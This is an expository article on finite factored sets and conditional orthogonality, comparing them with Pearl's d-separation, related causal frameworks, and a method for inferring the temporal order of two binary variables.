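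Keeping only the factors can also reverse the order of two variables. Suppose a hall light is on exactly when the upstairs and downstairs switches are in different positions, and a device computes the position of the upstairs switch from the light and the downstairs switch. In Pearl's graph, an arrow runs from the light to the device's reading. In a factored set with the two switches as factors, the reading is the same partition as the upstairs switch. The reading's history contains only that switch, while the light's history contains both, so the reading is strictly before the light.

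Every partition of a factored set has a history, even if no one has added it as a variable to a graph. For example, once the factors are fixed, so is the place in the order of whether both switches are up, or whether the reading agrees with the light. Pearl's general theory also allows background variables to depend on each other. The factors in a factored set are independent, so it has to represent such a dependence with an additional factor that appears in both variables' histories.

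## Conditional orthogonality and d-separation

Two variables with disjoint histories are independent when we know nothing else. Causal discovery also uses independences that appear or disappear once we learn the value of a third variable. We can find these in a graph using d-separation. Garrabrant defined a counterpart for factored sets, called conditional orthogonality, and proved that it matches conditional independence exactly. The definition starts from the history of a variable given that some event has happened.

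### Conditional history

Let E be an event, meaning a subset of the factored set S. The history of a variable X given E is the smallest set J of factors that meets two requirements:

1. Any two elements of E that agree on every factor in J have the same value of X.
2. For any elements s and t of E, the element with the coordinates of s for the factors in J and the coordinates of t for the rest also belongs to E.

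The first requirement is the ordinary definition of history, restricted to E. The second ensures that E creates no link between the factors in J and the others. If E is all of S, the second requirement always holds, because a factored set has an element for every combination of coordinates.

Two independent coins show why the second requirement is necessary. Suppose we learn that they match, so E contains only HH and TT. The first coin alone meets requirement 1 because it determines its own value. It fails requirement 2 because taking the first coin from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which is not in E. The second coin alone also determines the first coin's value given a match, but it fails requirement 2 for the same reason. The empty set of factors fails requirement 1 because the first coin still has two possible values. Only the set of both coins meets both requirements, so the history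 of the first coin given a match contains both coins, as does the history of the second.

Without requirement 2 there would be no smallest set, as we saw earlier with the strings 00 and 11. If we tried to avoid this by choosing each coin as its own history, the coins would have disjoint histories given a match, even though each one reveals the other.

The history of a third coin that is not involved in the match still contains only that coin. Garrabrant proved that every nonempty event divides the factors into blocks, linking the factors within each block but not those in different blocks. Here the first two coins form one block and the third coin forms another. A conditional history always consists of whole blocks, so a set that meets both requirements can stop meeting them when a factor is added. For the third coin, the set containing only that coin meets both requirements, but the set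 containing the first and third coins does not.

Conditioning can also shrink a history. If we learn that the first coin landed heads, its value becomes constant, so its history given that event is empty.

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value z of Z, the history of X given z and the history of Y given z have no factor in common. For example, let X and Y be the results of two coin flips, and let Z be whether both coins landed heads. If they did, X and Y are constants and their histories are empty. If they did not, the remaining outcomes are HT, TH and TT, so heads on one coin implies tails on the other, and X and Y are not orthogonal given Z.

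### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution factorizes over a factored set if the factors are independent of one another, so that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates. Garrabrant called the following result the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets:

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every distribution P that factorizes over the set, P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z) for all values x, y and z.

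To see that orthogonality implies independence, fix a value z and let J be the history of X given z. By requirement 2, an element belongs to the event z exactly when its coordinates in J lie in one set and its other coordinates lie in another. Let p and q be the probabilities of these two sets. Learning that X = x narrows only the first set, to one with probability p′. Learning that Y = y narrows only the second, to one with probability q′, because the history of Y has no factor in J. Since the factors are independent,

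P(z) = pq, P(x, z) = p′q, P(y, z) = pq′ and P(x, y, z) = p′q′.

Both sides of the equation in the theorem are therefore pp′qq′.

The converse is harder. Garrabrant proved it by turning events into polynomials. Each part of each factor becomes an unknown, each element becomes the product of the unknowns for its coordinates, and an event becomes the sum of its elements. With two coins, the unknowns are h₁ and t₁ for the first and h₂ and t₂ for the second:

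| Event | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| the first coin lands heads | h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ = h₁(h₂ + t₂) |
| the coins match | h₁h₂ + t₁t₂ |
| any outcome | (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂) |

Replacing the unknowns with probabilities gives the probability of the event. A match puts the coins in a single block, and its polynomial is irreducible, meaning it is not a product of smaller polynomials. Garrabrant proved that the polynomial of any nonempty event is a product of irreducible polynomials, one for each block.

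Now suppose that X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes. Let Q(z) be the polynomial of the event z, Q(x, z) that of x and z together, and so on. The proof has four steps.

1. The expression Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) − Q(x, y, z) · Q(z) is zero whenever the unknowns are probabilities. It is also zero for any other positive numbers, because rescaling turns them into probabilities. A polynomial that is zero for all positive numbers is the zero polynomial, so Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) and Q(x, y, z) · Q(z) are the same polynomial.
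2. Suppose that some factor b belongs to both histories given z, and let r be the irreducible polynomial for the block containing b. Since r divides Q(z), it divides Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) for every x and y.
3. Irreducible polynomials behave like prime numbers, so r must divide one of the two terms. If r failed to divide Q(x, z) for some x and Q(y, z) for some y, it could not divide the product of those two. So r divides Q(x, z) for every x, or it divides Q(y, z) for every y.
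4. If r divides Q(x, z) for every x, then learning X tells us nothing more about the factors in that block. The factors outside the block are enough to settle X given z, so b is not in the history of X after all. The same argument applies to Y.

For the two coins given a match, the test in step 1 fails. If x and y are both "heads", the first product is h₁²h₂² and the second is h₁h₂(h₁h₂ + t₁t₂). The second is larger by h₁h₂t₁t₂, which is positive for any biases that let each coin land either way, so the coins are dependent given a match.

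### Mayer's proof

Matthias Mayer developed a second proof of the converse. It appears in the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, where conditional orthogonality is called structural independence. The proof changes the probabilities of one factor at a time and tracks the effect on two events A and B, given a third event C.

Let P and P′ be distributions that factorize and differ only in the probabilities of one factor, and let R be their average. Averages of such distributions do not usually factorize, but R does, because P and P′ agree on every other factor. If A and B are independent given C in all three distributions, and C has positive probability, then expanding the equation for R gives

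(P(A | C) − P′(A | C)) · (P(B | C) − P′(B | C)) = 0.

The change from P to P′ can therefore alter the conditional probability of A or of B, but not both. If it alters A's, then every sufficiently similar change to the same factor also alters A's, and so leaves B's unchanged. A polynomial in one unknown with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere, so Mayer concludes that no change to this factor ever alters the conditional probability of B, and hence that no factor can affect both events.

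The other half of the proof shows that the factors that can affect A given C are exactly the history of A given C. The difficult step is to show that these factors meet requirement 2. Mayer starts with a distribution that gives every element a positive probability and conditions it on C. He proves that, under the conditioned distribution, the factors that can affect A are independent of the rest. This distribution is therefore a product of two distributions, so the outcomes with positive probability also form a product. Those outcomes are exactly the elements of C, so C splits as requirement 2 specifies.

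Garrabrant's proof gives an algebraic test for orthogonality. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when Q(z) always divides Q(x, z) · Q(y, z). Mayer's proof needs more intermediate results, but it explains conditional histories in terms of probability. An event's conditional history contains the factors whose probabilities can change the event's conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues describe his as the more elegant proof.

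### Accidental independence

The theorem requires independence in every distribution that factorizes, because a single one can contain coincidences, such as the earlier one with two fair coins. If the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first coin and the match are independent when this quantity is zero:

P(first coin heads, match) − P(first coin heads) · P(match) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

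It is zero only if the first coin always lands the same way or the second coin is fair. On a square with p along one side and q along the other, these cases form three lines with no area.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call strong completeness. If X and Y are independent given Z throughout some nonempty open set of distributions that factorize, then they are orthogonal given Z. An open set that contains a distribution also contains every other one close enough to it. To prove this result, they pick a distribution in the open set and gradually change the probabilities of its factors into those of any other distribution. Along this path, the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in the distance travelled. The polynomial is zero for the first part of the path, which lies in the open set, so it is zero at the end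 too.

Christopher Meek proved a similar result in 1995 for causal graphs with discrete variables. For almost every choice of conditional probabilities, the only independences in the resulting distribution are those that d-separation implies. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all choices. The same holds for factored sets, because a finite set has only finitely many triples of partitions, and each accidental independence occurs only where some nonzero polynomial is zero.

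Coincidences can still cause problems in practice despite having zero volume, because near-coincidences have positive volume. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time and the first is fair, the correlation between the first coin and the match is only 0.02. A researcher would need about 10,000 pairs of tosses for that correlation to reach twice its standard error. This problem affects both frameworks when researchers use them to infer structure from limited data.

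### From a causal graph to a factored set

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph with finitely many possible values into a factored set. They create one factor for each node and each configuration of its parents' values, which specifies the node's value in that configuration. One then computes the nodes' values in the order of the arrows. A node without parents takes the value of its only factor, and every other node uses the factor that matches its parents' values.

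For a binary X with an arrow to a binary Y, this gives one factor for X and two for Y, so the set has eight elements. The earlier model of rain and wet pavement has this form. The factors' probabilities are the entries of the graph's probability tables, here 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. In general, a binary node with k binary parents needs 2ᵏ factors.

Every distribution that factorizes over the new set produces one that fits the graph, and every distribution that fits the graph can be produced this way. Garrabrant and colleagues state that this correspondence is one-to-one, which is true only if every configuration of the parents has a positive probability. For example, if it rained every day, the observed distribution would not determine how likely the pavement was to be wet without rain. Their later results still hold in such cases because they don't require the correspondence to be one-to-one.

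Adding the third node of the earlier chain, in which wet pavement makes people slip, gives five factors and 32 elements. The factor R is whether it rains, W₁ and W₀ are whether the pavement would be wet with and without rain, and S₁ and S₀ are whether someone would slip on wet and dry pavement.

| What we know | History of rain | History of slipping |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | R | R, W₁, W₀, S₁, S₀ |
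| the pavement is wet | R, W₁, W₀ | S₁ |
| the pavement is dry | R, W₁, W₀ | S₀ |

Rain and slipping share a factor, but not once we know the state of the pavement. They are therefore orthogonal given the pavement, as d-separation predicts for a chain.

An alarm that responds to burglaries and earthquakes is an example of a collider. The two causes have one factor each and the alarm has four, so the set has 64 elements. Without further information, the histories of burglary and earthquake are disjoint. Now suppose we know that the alarm rang. One element of this event has a burglary, no earthquake and an alarm that rings only for a burglary alone. Another has an earthquake, no burglary and an alarm that rings only for an earthquake alone. Combining the burglary from the first element with the earthquake from the second gives both at once. Neither element's alarm rings in that case, so the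 combination is not in the event. So given that the alarm rang, the history of burglary must include the factor for earthquakes, and vice versa.

The conversion also preserves order. The history of a node contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors, so node X is an ancestor of node Y exactly when X is strictly before Y. But order alone does not determine which nodes are direct causes. Adding an arrow from rain to slipping leaves the order of the three nodes unchanged, although it raises the number of factors from five to seven.

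### D-separation as a special case

The classical theorem about d-separation has the same two halves. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that d-separation guarantees independence in every distribution that fits the graph, and Dan Geiger and Pearl proved the converse.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim that two sets of nodes are d-separated by a third exactly when they are orthogonal given the third in the converted factored set, and that the classical theorem follows from theirs. The first claim is correct, so d-separation is a special case of conditional orthogonality. However, their printed proof of this claim uses the classical theorem as a premise, so deriving the classical theorem from that proof would be circular. They say that a direct proof is possible but do not give one. Such a proof would have to show, without using probabilities, that conditioning ties the factors of two nodes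 together exactly when an unblocked path connects the nodes. The rain and alarm examples show this for two small graphs.

The fundamental theorem also covers cases that the classical one does not. The classical theorem considers every way a node could depend on its parents, whereas a variable in a factored set is one particular function of the factors. Suppose someone tosses two coins and keeps a record. The record is T if the first coin lands tails, and HH or HT, depending on the second coin, if the first lands heads. In a causal graph, arrows run from both coins to the record, so the record is a collider and the coins are not d-separated given it.

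In the factored set, when the record is T, the first coin is constant and the second can land either way. When the record is HH or HT, both coins are constant. The coins are therefore orthogonal given the record, and so independent given it, whatever their biases. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem derives this from the function that produces the record, which the graph leaves out. Geiger, Verma and Pearl had already extended d-separation to some deterministic nodes in 1990, as D-separation (with a capital D), but Garrabrant's theorem applies to every partition of the set.

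### Response functions

The conversion resembles one that Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994 for calculating the probabilities of counterfactuals. They gave each node a single response-function variable, whose value specifies how the node responds to every configuration of its parents. For rain and wet pavement, the response-function variable has four possible values, and the two pavement factors have the same four combinations:

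| Response of the pavement | Wet with rain | Wet without rain | Probability if the two factors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wet | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| wet only with rain | yes | no | 0.81 |
| wet only without rain | no | yes | 0.01 |
| never wet | no | no | 0.09 |

Balke and Pearl allow any probabilities for the four responses. Garrabrant and colleagues make the two factors independent, so the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 determine all four. This additional assumption affects the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose that it rained and the pavement was wet. With independent factors, the probability that the pavement would have been dry without the rain is 0.81 / 0.9, or 0.9. Without this assumption, if we know only that the pavement is wet on 90 per cent of days with rain and 10 per cent of days without, the probability can be anything from about 0.89 to 1. Even an experiment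 that controlled the rain would not narrow this range, because we can't observe the same day both with and without rain.

Representing d-separation does not require the extra assumption. One could merge the two pavement factors into one four-part factor, which is Balke and Pearl's variable. The set would still have eight elements, and any distribution that fits the graph would still come from a distribution on the set that factorizes over the new factors. By the fundamental theorem, the merged version gives the same orthogonalities between nodes. The basic idea of the conversion was therefore already available in Pearl's framework. Using separate factors matches the graph's probability tables entry by entry, but requires an untestable assumption about counterfactuals.

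### Size and infinite sets

The number of elements grows very quickly with the number of parents. A binary node with three binary parents has eight factors, which multiply the size of the set by 256. With five parents it has 32 factors, which multiply it by more than four billion. A graph's probability table for a binary node with k binary parents also needs 2ᵏ entries, so both frameworks use the same number of probabilities. Factored sets require extra computation when a method has to list the elements, for example to check requirement 2 directly. Geiger, Verma and Pearl gave an algorithm for d-separation that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Neither of the two papers on factored sets gives a comparable algorithm for conditional histories.

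The fundamental theorem is also limited to finite sets. It therefore excludes variables such as temperature if they can take any value in a range, whereas d-separation guarantees independence for many continuous distributions too. In 2021 Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem extends to sets with finitely many factors, even if the factors have infinitely many parts. Histories are still well defined in that case, but his proof does not carry over directly. The definitions in the 2024 paper still cover only finite sets.

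Garrabrant expected the theorem to fail with infinitely many factors. For an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses, with one factor per toss, let X be whether every toss lands heads and Y whether every toss lands tails. Both variables depend on every toss, so a reasonable definition should not count them as orthogonal. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of the two events has probability zero. A variable that almost surely takes one value is independent of everything, so X and Y are independent in every distribution that factorizes.

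Even the definition of history is a problem here. Let Z be whether the sequence contains only finitely many heads. Changing one toss never changes Z, so we can leave out any single factor and still determine Z from the rest. The intersection of all the sets of factors that determine Z is therefore empty, although Z is not constant. If we took this intersection as the history, Z would be orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant thought this might be acceptable, since Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that such an event has probability zero or one and is therefore independent of itself.

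He considered two other definitions. One would count two variables as orthogonal if disjoint sets of factors determine them. The other, which he preferred, would first merge the infinitely many factors into finitely many groups and require the variables to be orthogonal for some such grouping. He conjectured that only this last definition could preserve the standard rules for reasoning about conditional independence. He wanted an infinite theory mainly to describe continuous time. A causal graph has arrows from one variable to the next, but "before" in a factored set is defined by comparing histories, which does not require time to come in steps.

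## Variables that are functions of other variables

Scientists often describe the same system both in detail and in summary. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. Using an average as their main example, Garrabrant and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that one causal graph generally can't represent both descriptions, because no graph then has d-separations that match the independences in the data.

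### Readings and their mean

Let X be a list of readings, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus independent noise. Suppose, for instance, that two thermometers each show 0 or 2 degrees, so the mean is 0, 1 or 2. A clerk reports the mean but sometimes adds a degree by mistake. X is then the pair of readings, Y is the mean and Z is the report. Three things follow:

- The report is independent of the readings given the mean. If the mean is 1, it makes no difference to the clerk which thermometer showed 0 and which showed 2.
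- The report is independent of the mean given the readings. The readings determine the mean, so learning the mean as well adds nothing.
- The report is not independent of the readings and the mean together, because a higher mean makes a higher report more likely.

No causal graph over these variables has d-separations that match their independences. Since the report depends on the other variables, an arrow must connect it to the readings or the mean, and two nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated. But the report is independent of the readings given the mean, and of the mean given the readings, so neither arrow is possible. The natural graph, X → Y → Z, misses the second independence. The same argument applies if each thermometer has its own node.

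Faithfulness also failed for two fair coins and a variable for whether they match, but biasing the coins slightly restored it. Changing the probabilities doesn't restore it for the readings and their mean, because the readings determine the mean whatever the probabilities are.

A factored set can represent all three facts. It needs one factor for each reading and one for the clerk's error:

| What we know | History of the readings | History of the mean | History of the report |
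|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both readings | both readings | both readings, error |
| the mean is 1 | both readings | none | error |
| both readings | none | none | error |

Without conditioning, the report shares factors with both the readings and the mean. It shares none with the readings given the mean, and none with the mean given the readings. If the thermometers hang in the same room and tend to agree, their readings are not independent, but using a single factor to represent the pair gives the same result.

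### Six axioms

The mean conflicts with causal graphs because d-separation satisfies a general rule that probabilistic independence does not. In 1986 Pearl and Azaria Paz proposed a list of such rules, or axioms, for statements of the form "A is irrelevant to B once we know D". Garrabrant and colleagues use these axioms to compare independence, d-separation and orthogonality. In the table, ⊥ stands for any of these three relations, and every statement may be conditional on a further variable D.

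| Axiom | Rule | Independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | if A ⊥ B, then B ⊥ A | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | if A ⊥ (B, C), then A ⊥ B | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | if A ⊥ (B, C), then A ⊥ C given B | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | if A ⊥ B, and A ⊥ C given B, then A ⊥ (B, C) | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | if A ⊥ B given C, and A ⊥ C given B, then A ⊥ (B, C) | no | yes | no |
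| Composition | if A ⊥ B and A ⊥ C, then A ⊥ (B, C) | no | yes | yes |

By contraction, for example, if learning B gives us no information about A, and learning C gives us none once we know B, then learning both gives us none. Orthogonality satisfies the first four axioms because, by the fundamental theorem, it is equivalent to independence in every distribution that factorizes, and independence in each of those distributions satisfies them.

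The intersection axiom fails for a report that depends on a set of readings only through their mean. The report is independent of the readings given the mean, and of the mean given the readings. The axiom would imply that the report is independent of the readings and the mean together, which is false because the report depends on the mean.

D-separation satisfies intersection in every graph. If an unblocked path leads from A to B or C, we can cut it where it first reaches either. If the shortened path ends at B, C is not on it, so knowing C doesn't block it. A and B are then not d-separated given C, which contradicts one of the premises. The same reasoning applies if the path ends at C. Adding unobserved nodes therefore can't produce a graph that matches the mean example.

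In probability, intersection holds only under an extra condition. The two premises imply that, for any readings and mean that can occur together, the report has the same probabilities given the readings as given the mean. If every pair of readings could occur with every mean, all of these probabilities would have to be equal, and the report would be independent of both. But readings of 0 and 0 occur only with a mean of 0, and readings of 2 and 2 only with a mean of 2, so the report can have different probabilities in those two cases.

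Intersection therefore holds when every combination of values has a positive probability. A variable that is a function of others rules out some combinations, so a relation meant to represent independence among such variables must be able to violate intersection. Garrabrant and colleagues count it as an advantage that orthogonality can do so. When intersection fails, a variable may have several minimal sets of other variables that make everything else irrelevant to it. The mean alone is one such set for the report, and the two readings together are another.

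### A message and its key

Composition fails for probability because two variables together can provide information about a third that neither provides alone. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a message, a key of random bits, and an encrypted message. Each encrypted bit is the exclusive-or of a message bit and a key bit, so it is 1 when the two differ. If the key bits are fair, the encrypted message and the key are each independent of the original message, but anyone who has both can read it.

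In the factored set, the message and the key are separate factors. The encrypted message has both in its history, so it is not orthogonal to the message. The premise of composition is therefore not met. Composition always holds for orthogonality, because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories.

Any bias in a key bit would leak information about the message bit. The independence depends on the same coincidence as with the matching coins, except that here someone chose the probability on purpose. The assumption that coincidences don't happen is therefore least safe for systems designed to hide information.

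Garrabrant and colleagues explain that independence concerns whether one variable provides information about another, while orthogonality concerns whether the same source of randomness influences both. Because of this difference, no factored set has orthogonalities that match all the independences among the message, the key and the encrypted message. The message would have to be orthogonal to the key and to the encrypted message separately, and by composition it would then be orthogonal to the two together.

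So some distributions have no perfect map in either framework. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every distribution with a perfect graph also has a perfect factored space model, and that the reverse is false. Their counterexample has two variables, a number that can be 0, 1 or 2 and an indicator of whether that number is positive. Given the number, the indicator is constant and therefore independent of itself. In a graph, only conditioning on a node can separate it from itself. This counterexample depends on comparing a node with itself, so the mean is the more convincing case.

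### Does D-separation miss the mean?

Garrabrant and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they claim that even D-separation, the 1990 extension of d-separation to deterministic nodes, does not cover the mean example.

The test for D-separation, written with a capital D, first finds every node that the known variables determine. These variables determine themselves, and they determine any deterministic node whose parents they determine. The test applies this rule repeatedly until it adds no more nodes. Mooij (2026) proves in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that D-separation given a set of variables is the same as ordinary d-separation given all the nodes that the set determines.

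In the graph X → Y → Z, the readings X determine the mean Y. A path is blocked if the known variables determine one of its ends, so knowing the readings blocks Y → Z, the only path between the mean and the report Z. The mean and the report are therefore D-separated given the readings. According to Mooij, the 1990 definition already included this rule about ends. Checking only the nodes between the ends would give the opposite answer, because Y → Z has none. D-separation also gives the right answer for the other two facts about the mean, so it violates intersection as well.

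Other work on deterministic nodes supports this reading. In *Causal Networks* (1988), Verma and Pearl described an earlier version called ID-separation, in which any node on a path blocks it if the known variables determine that node. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998), which gives a fast procedure for finding irrelevant variables in a network, includes the more general result that known variables determine a node exactly when they make it irrelevant to every node in the network, including itself. The mean is a simple example, since the readings determine it.

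Garrabrant and colleagues are nevertheless right that some variables are independent without being D-separated. Suppose a graph has arrows from the temperature in Celsius to the temperature in Fahrenheit and to ice cream sales. The Fahrenheit temperature determines the Celsius temperature, so the Celsius temperature and sales are independent given the Fahrenheit temperature. They aren't D-separated, because D-separation only accounts for parents determining their children, and here the child determines its parent. In a factored set, the two temperatures are the same partition, so the Celsius temperature has an empty history given the Fahrenheit temperature.

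Similarly, in the earlier example of two coin tosses, the rule for recording the result makes the coins independent given the record, but they are not D-separated given it.

D-separation misses these independences because it uses only a graph and a list of the deterministic nodes, not the functions those nodes compute. Verma and Pearl reported that ID-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph and the list. A factored set also includes the functions, so it can represent more independences, but only for someone who knows or assumes the functions.

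### Constraints and levels of description

Other researchers have modified causal models to allow fixed relationships among variables. In 2023 Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock introduced causal models with constraints. Their example is total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. An ordinary structural causal model lets an experimenter set all three to values that don't add up. The three researchers add a constraint that excludes those values, and a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation.

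In the causal constraints models of Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Mooij (2020), each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. Garrabrant and colleagues object that both approaches add constraints to a fixed list of variables, instead of treating every function of the variables as a variable too. They also point out that neither approach has a criterion for independence like d-separation for graphs.

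Causal abstraction keeps the detailed description and the summary in separate models, with a function from one to the other. For a gas, one model describes the particles, the other describes the temperature, and the function computes the temperature from the particles. The two models are consistent if intervening on the particles and then computing the temperature gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the temperature model. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers keep the models separate because no causal graph can include both levels and still be a perfect map. They would prefer a single model, partly because some systems may not have distinct levels. They speculate that in a language model that reasons about its own reasoning, summaries of thoughts may influence the thoughts.

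However, a factored set doesn't define what setting the mean would do, although it can represent the fact that the clerk's report depends only on the mean. If both thermometers show 0, raising either reading to 2 raises the mean to 1. The choice of reading doesn't affect the clerk's report, but it does affect a heater connected to the first thermometer. "Set the mean to 1" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and in causal abstraction the map between models has to specify which changes to the readings carry it out.

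### Equations as nodes

Mooij, a mathematician at the University of Amsterdam, makes this ambiguity the centre of his 2026 paper. His bipartite graphical causal models have two kinds of node, one for variables and one for equations, with an edge wherever a variable appears in an equation. His main example is a bath with the tap running and the drain open, after the water level has settled. Ignoring constants, three equations describe it:

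- outflow = inflow
- outflow = drain area × √pressure
- pressure = gravity × depth

An algorithm that Herbert Simon published in 1953 finds the order in which to solve them. Inflow gives the outflow, outflow and drain area give the pressure, and pressure and gravity give the depth. But there are several ways to fix the depth at a chosen value, and each replaces a different equation:

| Way of fixing the depth | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
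|---|---|---|---|
| cut the bath at that height so that it overflows | outflow = inflow | drain area × √(gravity × depth) | gravity × depth |
| disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | outflow = drain area × √pressure | inflow | gravity × depth |
| seal the bath at that height, completely full | pressure = gravity × depth | inflow | (inflow / drain area)² |

An ordinary structural causal model gives each variable its own equation, so an intervention can set the depth in only one way. Mooij's models specify which equation the intervention replaces.

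The original bath also works well as a factored set if each quantity takes only finitely many values. Mooij assumes that the background variables (inflow, drain area and gravity) can take every combination of values, as factors must. The history of the outflow contains only the inflow, the history of the pressure contains the inflow and the drain area, and the history of the depth contains all three. Outflow is therefore before pressure, and pressure is before depth, which is the order Simon's algorithm finds.

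In the overflowing bath, the order reverses. The depth is constant, the pressure depends only on gravity, and the outflow depends on gravity and the drain area. A factored set can describe either bath, but nothing in it connects the two. Mooij's model connects them by replacing one equation.

Mooij also extends D-separation to these graphs, calls the extension B-separation, and proves that B-separated variables are independent. In the original bath, for example, depth and outflow are independent given the pressure. This partly answers the complaint that models with constraints lack a criterion for independence, but only partly because Mooij's models are, as he says, less general than causal constraints models.

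### Hidden causes, selected data and values without probabilities

Recent work on hidden causes also uses determinism. In *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) ask which causal graphs remain indistinguishable even after experiments, when some variables are hidden and the data include only selected cases. They require each observed variable to be a deterministic function of its parents, so any randomness must come from unobserved variables. The background variables likewise supply the randomness in a factored space model.

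One of their examples closely resembles the two matching coins. Suppose researchers see only cases where two variables, each 0 or 1, are equal. If an experimenter sets one variable to 0, the other is 0 in every case that remains. If a hidden common cause had made the variables agree instead, setting one to 0 would leave the other at 0 only half the time. Conditional histories capture the link that selection creates between the coins, but they can't express how it differs from a common cause under intervention, because factored sets don't include interventions.

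Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, come closer to the idea behind orthogonality. They wanted to explain why d-separation works, and to do so without probability, partly because independences can arise by accident. Their account uses structural causal models and defines separation by how values spread through the graph. They took the idea from noninterference, a computer security standard that forbids changes in a secret input from changing a public output.

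Zhang and colleagues proved that their condition is equivalent to d-separation, so it has the same limitation with the mean. They checked the proof with the Rocq proof assistant. Like their condition, orthogonality depends on how values vary together and not on particular probabilities, but it also uses the specific functions in the model.

### Reception among researchers on causality

These researchers share several concerns with Garrabrant but show little sign of using his framework. Mooij's reference list includes neither the 2021 nor the 2024 paper on factored sets. Carey and colleagues do not mention factored sets in their review of related work. Zhang and colleagues review only two frameworks for causality, structural causal models and potential outcomes.

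In *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025), Halpern, Oliver Richardson and a third author thank Matthias Mayer, who found the second proof of the fundamental theorem, for pointing out several minor problems with their presentation. This is a much weaker connection than adopting his framework would be.

The 2024 paper lists no journal or conference, and it is hard to find a peer-reviewed version or published research that builds on it. The lack of interventions may be part of the reason, since predicting their effects is a main use of causal models. The lack of graphs probably isn't, because causal spaces also start from a set of outcomes instead of a graph. But causal spaces define interventions, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) already extends them to counterfactuals.

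## Inferring which of two binary variables comes first

Garrabrant's main example of inferring order from data has only two variables, both binary. Suppose someone sends bits down a noisy line that sometimes flips them. X is the bit at one end and Y is the bit at the other, and an observer with a long list of pairs wants to know which end is the sender's. Garrabrant adds a third variable, N = X xor Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they agree. If X is independent of N, and the independence is not a coincidence, then X is before Y.

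### The proof from histories

Let X be 1 with probability 0.3, and let the line flip a bit with probability 0.1, whichever bit it is. Then X and N are independent, and together they determine Y:

| X | N | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

Y is 1 with probability 0.34, and it is not independent of N. X and Y differ in 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21 per cent, of the cases where Y is 1, but in only 0.03 / 0.66, or about 5 per cent, of the cases where Y is 0. They differ in 10 per cent of cases whether X is 0 or 1, so the observer can tell X from Y.

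Turning this asymmetry into an order takes two premises. The first is that X and N are orthogonal, so their histories share no factor. This goes beyond the data, which can show only that X and N are independent. The second is that N is not constant. Each of X, Y and N is a function of the other two, and Garrabrant derives the order from that:

1. X is a function of Y and N, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or the history of N. The histories of X and N share no factor, so the whole history of X lies inside the history of Y.
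2. N is a function of X and Y, so by the same argument the history of N lies inside the history of Y.
3. Y is a function of X and N, so its history contains nothing beyond theirs. The history of Y is therefore the union of the other two.
4. N is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X, so X is strictly before Y.

Since X is not constant either, N is also strictly before Y. The proof does not establish an order between X and N. It works for variables with more than two values too. If X and Y each take integer values from 0 to m − 1, N can be the remainder when Y − X is divided by m, and each variable is again a function of the other two.

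Rohin Shah presents the example as a puzzle about three bits, each the exclusive-or of the other two. Two of them came from independent biased coins, and someone computed the third from those two. Exactly one pair of bits is independent, and the remaining bit is the computed one.

Garrabrant also takes the result to be about concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could describe every symbol without a word for colour. But colour is independent of number, while grueness is not if the probabilities are uneven, so in that case the inference puts colour before grueness.

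### The same inference with a causal graph

A search over X and Y alone can't orient the arrow. The only independence to test is between X and Y, and the test shows that they are dependent. An arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, and a hidden common cause all fit that result.

Garrabrant presented this as an order that factored sets can infer and Pearl's approach can't. However, a standard search reaches the same answer if N is on its list of variables. The PC algorithm, a classical method due to Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge when it finds that the pair is independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. For X, Y and N it proceeds as follows:

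- It deletes the edge between X and N, which are independent.
- It keeps the edge between X and Y. They are dependent, and remain so given N, because X then determines Y.
- It keeps the edge between N and Y for the same reason.
- X and N are now both connected to Y but not to each other, and the algorithm did not need to condition on Y to separate them. In a chain or a fork it would have needed to, so Y must be a collider: X → Y ← N.

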